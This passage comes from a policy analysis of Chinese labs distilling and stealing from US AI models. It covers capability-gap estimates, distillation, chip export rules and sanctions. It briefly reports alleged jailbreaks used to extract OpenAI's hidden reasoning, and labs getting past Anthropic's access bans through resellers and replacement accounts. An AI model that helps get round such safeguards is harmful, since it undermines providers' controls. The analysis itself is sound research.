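A lab with 20,000 chips and year-old methods would need 27 months to match the American model at the slow end and about 80 at the fast end. With the stolen recipe, it would need 15 months in either case, which is still too late. With 100,000 chips, stealing the recipe would save only about two and a half months at the slow end and 13 at the fast end.

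A thief with few chips may also gain less from a stolen recipe than these figures imply. In another 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues argued that most of the historical gains depended on scale, and that methods had improved much more slowly for small models. A recipe that triples the effective compute of a very large training run might therefore help a small one considerably less.

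The estimates also assume a steady average rate, while real progress includes sudden jumps such as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek published a similar approach with R1 four months later. Someone who had stolen OpenAI's method on the day of the announcement would therefore have gained about four months on DeepSeek. Four months of progress at the average rate is a factor of only 1.4, but the advantage on reasoning tasks would surely have been much larger.

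Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the value of secrets far higher in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that American labs could gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power if they kept their methods secret. That equals two to four years of progress at the rate he used, about 3.2-fold a year. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default. The four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggest a much shorter lead, at least for the method behind those models.

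How long the benefit lasts depends on what the thief does with the recipe. If its researchers build on the stolen methods and keep improving them at the usual rate, they stay a year ahead of where they would have been. If they only use the methods until their own research catches up, the advantage shrinks from a factor of 3 to nothing within a year, averaging about 1.8 over that year. RAND assumes something closer to a lasting benefit when it argues that insights are worth more than weights. A lab with engineers as good as DeepSeek's could probably achieve that, but such a lab would also be the most likely to discover the methods without stealing them.

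### If models do the research

All this assumes that people do most of the research. *Situational Awareness* accepts that stolen GPT-4 weights would not do much for China without the recipe, but argues that this would change once a model can do the work of an AI researcher. A country that stole such a model could run many copies of it to develop better training recipes and better models, and the American lead could disappear.

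In Dean's scenario, China remains about six months behind until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the most advanced American model. By December 2027, the leading American lab has a model that makes AI research 1,000 times as fast. In Banerjee's more modest example, an unreleased model speeds up research fivefold.

The argument depends on how large this speed-up is. If a model does a share f of the research work and does it k times as fast as people, the overall speed-up is

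$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

A model that does half of the work ten times as fast makes research only 1.8 times as fast, because people still do the other half at their old pace. To reach Banerjee's fivefold speed-up, a model would have to do at least 80 per cent of the work, however fast it was. For Dean's thousandfold speed-up, at least 99.9 per cent of the work would have to run without waiting for people or for slow experiments.

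Suppose a thief has the model for four months before everyone else can use one just as good. If methods normally improve threefold a year, the thief's effective compute would grow by

$$3^{S/3}$$

in that time. Without the model, S is 1 and the gain is 1.4. With a speed-up of 1.2 it rises only to 1.6, and with a speed-up of 2 to 2.1. But a speed-up of 5 would give a gain of 6.2, more than twice as much as a recipe one year ahead. Somewhere between 2 and 5, the weights of a research model become worth more than such a recipe, provided that faster research leads to proportionally better methods.

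Models already do some AI development work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude run training jobs and Alibaba's staff used it to help build their development systems. This suggests researchers at both companies found Claude useful, but it doesn't show how much faster they worked. Even if a lab said that a model writes most of its code, we couldn't infer how much faster its research goes, because its researchers may spend more of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results.

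SenseTime and Alibaba also got this help without stealing weights, since Claude was on sale and they allegedly found ways around Anthropic's restrictions. A thief would gain only the advantage of the best unreleased model over the best one it could already use. For the argument in *Situational Awareness* to hold, a lab would have to keep a much better research model to itself, or block foreign access far more effectively than Anthropic did in 2026.

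Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check. *Situational Awareness* predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed without a publicly documented case, although such leaks could easily stay secret. Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single national effort around mid-2026. In September 2026, the US security agencies were still accusing six separate companies, which sell competing models, so that forecast already looks too early. Neither result refutes the argument about research models, and Dean's date for the theft has not yet come.

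A shortage of chips would limit what a thief could gain from a stolen model, even one that was very good at AI research. Testing each new method means training models with it, and a thief with a fifth of the American lab's chips can run about a fifth as many experiments of the same size. Running copies of the stolen model also takes chips. The copies could save some computing by choosing experiments better, but if testing takes up most of the research time, the thief would get much less from the same weights than the lab that trained them would.

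## The US-China capability gap and how much distillation explains it

If Chinese labs need American models to keep up, they should fall further behind whenever they lose access to them. Testing this requires a good measure of how far behind they are, but estimates for the second half of 2026 range from about two months to nine.

### Points and months on Epoch's index

The most careful estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. The index assumes that a model with ability C will get

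$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. Epoch estimates these values for all models and benchmarks together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which the Washington think tank published in October 2026. For the following summer, SCSP gives Claude Fable 5 163 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 158. The best American score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI finds, so a gap of Δ points is worth roughly

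$$\text{months}=12\times\frac{\Delta}{14}$$

That makes the gap about two and a half months in January 2025, almost eight in November 2025 and a little over four in July 2026.

The figure for January 2025 is low partly because OpenAI had not yet released its o3 model, which it announced on 20 December 2024 and released in April 2025. On Epoch AI's list, o3 has 146.8 points and the original R1 has 139.3. If the December version of o3 was as good as the released one, R1 was 7.5 points behind the best American model when R1 came out, and the gap grew only slightly during 2025.

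Epoch also measures the lag directly, by checking how much earlier an American model reached the same score as a Chinese one. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would equal about seven months, not four. The two estimates can differ because progress comes in jumps and because the scores are uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, for example, with an interval from 148 to 159.

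### Why other estimates disagree

Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index with fixed weights, which gives 58 per cent to agents and short coding problems. On this index scaling01 put K3 only about a month and a half behind in July, compared with about five months on a preliminary ECI. K3 scored 57 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), while its successor K3.1 Pro scored 47 in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do less well, such as one for how often a model makes things up, not because the newer model was worse. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same list as K3.1 Pro.

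Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, avoids this problem by always using the same early version of a related index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his results, reports that K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. A fixed set of tests makes old and new models comparable, but developers have had longer to prepare for it, and strong models' scores may cluster near the maximum.

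The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures skill at hacking, where developers have less reason to advertise their scores. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and let them attack simulated company networks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as American models from February 2026, and about as well on the networks as American models from November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI warns that this estimate covers only hacking, and that its set-up probably underrates open models slightly.

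| Measure | Date of the Chinese or open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, all Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch, best open-weight models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking tests | April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on a preliminary ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
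| Epoch, GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5, in Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on a fixed index | November 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

The broader measures suggest a gap of about six months. Percentages are less useful because a small percentage can represent months of progress. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On the ECI, a score of 158 is only 3 per cent below 163, but the best American models would normally take more than four months to gain those five points.

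All these lags also measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. The time until China matches today's best American model may be longer. scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April 2026, has 161 points, and projected that Chinese models would take 11 months, until March 2027, to reach its level. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February, so the company's internal lead was even longer, although Chinese labs have unreleased models too.

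### Kimi K3's strengths and weaknesses

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and by scaling01's count, 24 covered vision or agents and none covered long texts, hacking or advanced mathematics.

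Results from outside tests were more mixed. People who compared web pages built by different models preferred K3's to those of every other model tested, including Fable 5. The Decoder, citing Epoch's data, reported that K3 scored about 39 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then ran two joint tests of K3's hacking, and CAISI (2026) published the results. In the first, a model has to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The second is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely.

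| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it can carry out the attack, but not reliably. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would get much less help from those models. They also called the evaluation preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what they could run.

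### How benchmarks can flatter a distilled model

A lab that distils for particular skills will naturally choose ones that customers and reviewers notice. Its model can then match the teacher on tests that resemble the training data while falling short elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point with the example of OpenAI's "mini" models, which are worse at recalling facts than the full-sized ones. Nathan Lambert adds in Interconnects that Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently because a new company needs good scores to get noticed, and that this makes them look somewhat closer to US labs than they are.

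Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Kimi model released in November 2025, may be an example. It scored 6.5 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on Epoch's index, a gap equal to almost half a year of progress, but CAISI found only a modest improvement in its own tests of hacking, software, science and mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because V3.1 can run with or without written reasoning, and Epoch and CAISI may have used different modes.

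However, K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' test of office work, which uses documents that Artificial Analysis has never published. Moonshot can't have trained on those tasks, so K3's skill at them must be fairly general. But K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and it cost more than Opus 4.8.

Uneven results don't necessarily come from distillation, because a lab that used reinforcement learning to practise for popular benchmarks would get the same pattern. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes hacking ability as a more specific test. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of hacking and should be unusually weak at it, as K3 is.

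K3's mathematics results count against this argument, because K3 was also far behind on difficult mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distillation too, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was no further behind on AISI's hacking tests than Chinese models generally are on the ECI. Moonshot may simply have put little effort into either hacking or mathematics.

### Causes and what they predict

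Although SCSP is alarmed by distillation, it writes that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from its gains from distillation. Several explanations fit a gap of about six months, and they differ mainly in their predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is the main one |
|---|---|
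| Distillation | Chinese models improve soon after a better American model goes on sale, mostly in skills that its answers reveal, and fall back when labs lose access |
| Published research | Labs in every country catch up once a method is known, and progress slows when companies stop publishing |
| Own engineering | Chinese labs produce methods that others adopt, and keep improving without American models |
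| Talent | The labs with the best researchers lead, and changes in access make little difference |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Progress follows the supply of computing, and tighter chip rules delay large training runs |

Changes in the gap over time don't clearly show that distillation narrows it. The security agencies say a lot of distillation of American models happened in 2025, yet the gap widened from January to November. The gap had narrowed again by July 2026, and Anthropic's largest counts of distillation come from that period. But the gap might have widened more in 2025 without distillation, and the narrowing in 2026 had other possible causes.

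K3 is an example of how hard it is to separate the effect of distillation from those of chips and model size. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, and also of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If both charges are true, we can't tell from K3's quality which mattered more. The model also has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and size alone should make it better. Anthropic released Fable only 37 days before K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages of training. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, Axios reported.

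### The case for distillation as the main cause

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times. The September advisory says much the same.

The best argument for this view starts from China's shortage of chips. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so a lag of only about six months needs explaining. Distillation would help explain it, because a lab that buys an American model's answers is indirectly using American chips. Lambert points out that a lab with more money than chips has few other ways to get more computing power, and that getting into a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. CNAS also lists distillation among China's main ways around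 its shortage of computing power.

The timing is some evidence that distillation helped narrow the gap. scaling01 found that Moonshot and Zhipu have improved faster than the American labs on Artificial Analysis' index since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. The index leans towards coding and agents, which are also what MiniMax and Moonshot mostly asked Claude about. However, scaling01 picked the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, and he notes that catching up may be easier than leading. He found no sign on the ECI that China would overtake the US.

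### The case that it is one factor among several

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They may have an interest in downplaying distillation, as US officials have in emphasizing it, but some independent researchers also think it was only one factor.

Lambert thinks the benefit varies greatly by lab and by skill. He regards DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to have mattered for its next model, though the OpenThoughts results suggest this is too dismissive. For MiniMax and Moonshot, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give them 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had 20 billion. That much text could noticeably improve post-training, especially since Claude was an unusually good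 teacher for agents at the time. He still doesn't consider it crucial, and he doesn't expect anyone to be able to express its effect as a number of months.

Beren Millidge goes further and doesn't think losing access to American models' answers would hamper Chinese labs massively. In his view, those answers mostly give a model a start before reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. Chinese labs could hire experts instead, as American labs do, which he describes as distilling from people. He says Chinese labs distil from American models because that is cheaper and less trouble. His argument is a strong reply to the claim that distillation is indispensable, but a weaker reply to the claim that it saves time, because a lab would need months to recruit thousands of good experts and check their work.

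Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, sees distillation as a way to make up for a shortage of data. In his newsletter Interconnected, he contrasts independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with labs inside large companies such as Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance, which can use data from the company's other businesses. He thinks losing access to American models would set the independent labs back for a time and affect the others less.

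When Xu wrote, Anthropic had publicly accused only independent labs of distillation, and he took this as a sign that they needed it more than rich labs did. Anthropic has since attributed by far its largest count to Alibaba and has also accused Xiaomi. Rich labs evidently distil too, although they may still need it less. The independents' data shortage may also be less severe than Xu suggests, if Chinese labs really spend $500 million a year with American data suppliers.

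### Why it is cheaper to follow

Followers have an advantage even if they never query the leader's model. They know that the leader's method works and roughly what it does, so they can skip many of the failed experiments that went into inventing it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power.

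Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to make up for a large disadvantage in chips. The follower still has to spend perhaps three months on a training run while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu used more computing for experiments than for their final runs, so copying can't have let them skip all the failed experiments. The leaders also read Chinese papers. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese labs to out-invent the leaders either, because experiments need chips and American companies can pay researchers more.

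Epoch considers three routes (inventing, copying and distilling) and finds distilling the most promising for a lab short of chips. It tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, though distillation explains only part of that. Another is that people preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller "mini" version only about 56 per cent of the time.

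Those factors can be turned into months. If a follower has k times less effective compute than the leader, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the follower is behind by

$$\text{lag in months}=12\times\frac{\log k}{\log G}$$

Suppose G is 10, with a factor of about three from better methods and the rest from larger training runs. A lab with equally good methods would then be 12 months behind if it had ten times less computing, and 14 months behind if it had 16 times less. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to only 3.5 times less computing, so something must be making up a factor of about three to five. If G is only 5, that factor is between four and seven.

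Distillation could supply most of this if Epoch's guess is right, which is the strongest quantitative point in the US official's favour. But the calculation doesn't separate distillation from copied methods, smuggled chips or clever engineering. It also assumes that the best Chinese lab is as short of chips as China as a whole. American computing power is split among several rival labs and also has to serve hundreds of millions of users, so the Chinese lab's disadvantage in training may be smaller.

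ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar estimate, that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States closely. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", as in cycling. Drafting includes the use of proven methods, shared training environments, published papers and espionage as well as distillation, so its benefit of about seven months is an upper limit on the benefit of distillation alone. If distillation accounted for half of that, Chinese labs would be about ten months behind without it.

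### When access became harder

The best test of dependence would be to cut off some Chinese labs from US models and compare them with the rest. Several events come close to this experiment, but each has a flaw.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the start, but DeepSeek still built the comparable R1 within months. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using jailbreaks to get the hidden text, which DeepSeek denied. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek had access to the reasoning despite OpenAI's attempt to hide it. Google also stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation.

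Chinese labs evaded the ban on their use of Claude, so their progress under it doesn't show how they would manage without Claude. By Anthropic's own later counts, they collected far more from Claude after the company's first public accusations in February 2026, even though those accusations should have made distillation harder.

Withheld models are a better test, because nobody could buy their answers through a reseller. Chinese labs had no ordinary access to Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced it in April. The US government imposed temporary export controls on both Mythos and Fable, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. K3 still came out in July, even though analysts had not expected a Chinese model of Fable's class until early 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. But Chinese labs could still access Opus and GPT-5.5, and Fable was on sale for part of the time.

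Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI was 155.5, exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. There was thus no visible sign that the closed accounts or withheld models had slowed the best Chinese lab. But scaling01's 90 per cent interval for that score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, about two months of progress in either direction, so a slowdown of one or two months would not have been detectable.

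In the autumn of 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips in other Asian countries' data centres to Chinese companies, and in October Anthropic announced better defences against distillation. Zhipu then reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, and The Information reported that hidden chains of thought had become a problem for DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware, which collected these reports, said the gap could grow to nine months.

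This may be the first sign that Chinese labs suffer when they lose access, but two restrictions arrived at almost the same time, and Anthropic released a much better model. Zhipu's delay was reportedly due to chips, not distillation. In November, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which was closer to the American frontier by Raschka's measure than K3 had been, although Moonshot probably did much of the training before the new restrictions took effect.

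Releases in 2027 should help separate the causes. If chips are the main constraint, Chinese labs will postpone their largest training runs and their models will fall behind in every subject. If the labs depended on distillation, their models should fall behind first in coding and agentic tasks, and Moonshot and MiniMax should lose more than Alibaba and ByteDance if Xu is right.

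## What follows for export controls, sanctions and lab security

Chips, weights, outputs, recipes and data reach Chinese labs by different routes, so a measure that protects one often does not protect the others. The table lists the main American measures as of early December 2026.

| Asset | Present US measure | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for selling advanced chips to Chinese companies and, since November 2026, for renting out large numbers of them | Very large training runs on American chips | Smuggling, hidden ownership, small rentals, Chinese-made chips |
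| Weights | Hacking and trade-secret law, plus the labs' own security | Theft by amateurs, criminals and most employees | A capable state can get in, and US courts can't reach its spies |
| Outputs | Providers' terms, account bans and hidden reasoning, plus threats of sanctions | Cheap bulk collection through obvious fake accounts | Resellers, replacement accounts, second-hand transcripts |
| Recipes | Trade-secret law and secrecy inside the labs | Copying of documents and code | Staff talk and change jobs, and rivals rediscover methods |
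| Data | Contracts between labs and their suppliers | Resale of exclusive datasets | Suppliers can build something similar for a Chinese customer |

### Chips: the rule on renting abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted sales to third countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this wording did not clearly cover renting. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips.

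In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls on direct sales. It began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Just Security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has now stopped selling licensed H200s.

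BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued on 16 November that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's computing among them.

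A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts renting them out on this scale, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing used to train or supply models for Chinese companies. A Chinese lab therefore can't simply pay a foreign firm to train its models. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

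Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient or its parent company is American. The rule exempts computing that Chinese companies use only to recommend products or content. This exemption may be a weak point, because companies can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model.

BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly let it regulate such rentals. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS still maintains that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023,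 which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. Courts seldom overturn export controls, but a data centre operator facing a penalty would have a respectable argument that BIS lacked the authority.

Congress is close to going further. Eastland reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act concerns tracking where exported chips end up. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would make the Commerce Department notify Congress 30 days before approving certain chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities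 to stop a sale the president wanted. As of early December, none of the three bills was law.

### Weights: a control that never applied

The November rule also removed the only American export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required licences for chip exports worldwide and for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not open weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the weights control among the provisions that BIS has formally deleted.

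The loss of the export control on model weights has a limited direct effect on theft, because the control was aimed at companies that sold their weights abroad or stored them in foreign data centres. But BIS could have required good security as a condition of a licence. Without the control, American companies largely decide for themselves how well to guard their overseas copies, which are as useful to a spy as copies kept in the United States.

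Laws against hacking and trade-secret theft still apply. They can deter an employee like Linwei Ding, who lived within reach of an American court, but not a foreign intelligence service. Against a state, the labs' own technical defences matter more. For example, if a lab limited outgoing transfers to one megabyte per second, a 1.6-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to leave its data centre, which would give the lab a fair chance of noticing.

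### Distillation: warnings, bills and talks

Washington has so far responded to distillation mostly with warnings. By mid-October 2026, the government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Many people had expected listings after Michael Kratsios's memo in April and Bessent's threat of sanctions in July. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's July post, according to The Straits Times. The department probably had no newer executive order to cite.

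In July Kratsios also limited the administration's objection to large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing proprietary technology, and wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Nobody has said how much distillation counts as large-scale. Axios interpreted the distinction as a way to act against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

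Congress has not passed a law on distillation either. A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April, but the bill had still not passed on 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. A milder proposal dated 22 October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the federal standards agency NIST work with industry to define "distillation attack" and write voluntary standards for preventing such attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The three bills in the defence package concern chips and chip-making machines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that any bill that doesn't pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

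Diplomacy has produced even less. The talks in Chengdu in July ended without concrete Chinese commitments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after BIS announced its rule. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China, in its account of the meeting, also promised more cooperation on AI and drug control, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that the Chinese account did not mention AI chips.

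Nothing public suggests that Trump and Xi settled anything about distillation. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Would sanctions work?

Just Security offers the most detailed plan for punishing distillation. The government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. The legal standard is low, since BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. Next, the president would issue an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. He could then stop American cloud companies from providing the labs with computing for AI training, and sanction the executives and engineers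 behind the distillation campaigns and the resellers who supplied the accounts. If the labs kept distilling, the government would block nearly all dealings with them.

The first step would probably do little. One of the accused companies, Zhipu (Z.AI), is already on the list; BIS added it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu has since released a series of competitive models, and by Anthropic's account it went on distilling Claude. Exporting advanced chips to any company based in China already requires a licence, so a listing mainly extends that requirement to other American goods and software. Just Security acknowledges that some Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

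Sanctions on resellers look more promising. The labs need someone to supply thousands of working accounts, and a reseller that also serves ordinary customers in other countries has more to lose from being cut off from American banks. New resellers would appear, but they would probably charge more and be less reliable.

Full blocking sanctions would hurt the labs most, but they would also hurt American companies that use their models. Anysphere built Composer 2 on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's outputs. An Entity List designation restricts what Americans may send to a company, so downloading weights it has already published would probably remain legal. Blocking sanctions could forbid any payment to Moonshot, and cautious lawyers might tell clients to stop using its models altogether.

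China could also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, and Just Security considers export controls on critical minerals China's most powerful means of retaliation, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. That is a serious risk to take over a practice whose effect on Chinese models nobody has measured. It would make more sense to start with the resellers and keep the other measures in reserve.

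None of these measures covers the American companies that reportedly sell Chinese labs about $500 million of expert data a year. The US government could regulate those companies far more easily than a reseller of Claude accounts in Shenzhen. If it required licences for these sales, the companies would lose customers and Chinese labs would hire more experts at home. Even so, it is odd to threaten sanctions over a few million dollars' worth of Claude's answers while ignoring this trade.

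### What distillation implies for chip controls

People have drawn opposite conclusions about chip controls from the same allegations. Just Security argues that distillation undercuts the controls, because a lab can get capabilities from an American model that it would otherwise need American chips to develop. Anthropic and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argue that Chinese labs distil because they are short of chips. On this view, the controls are working and the government should keep them.

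The first argument holds only if distillation replaces a lot of computing. The table gives rough computing requirements, based on DeepSeek's published figures for V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which have about the same computing power as the H100. The last column shows how long a lab would need if it could rent only 750 chips, roughly the new limit. The fine-tuning rows assume the same amount of computing per token as V3's pre-training.

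| Task | Chip-hours | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning V3 once on 32 billion tokens (all three labs in Anthropic's February count) | 5,800 | 8 hours |
| Fine-tuning V3 once on 302 billion tokens (Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges) | 54,000 | 3 days |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | 8 days |
| Generating 302 billion tokens with a model five times as demanding as V3 | 390,000 | 3 weeks |
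| Training V3 from the start | 2,788,000 | 5 months |
| Serving 500 billion tokens a day with the more demanding model | 648,000 a day | Not possible, as it takes 27,000 chips |

Alibaba would have saved only about three weeks' use of 750 chips by having Claude write the training text. It would have saved more by not having to repeat the computing that Anthropic did to make Claude worth imitating, including failed experiments. But distillation doesn't replace pre-training the student model or running it for customers, and these tasks take the most chips.

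It can still shorten the lag. If distillation reduces the computing a lab needs by a factor of d, the earlier formula for its lag, with k for its shortage of effective compute and G for the leader's yearly growth, becomes

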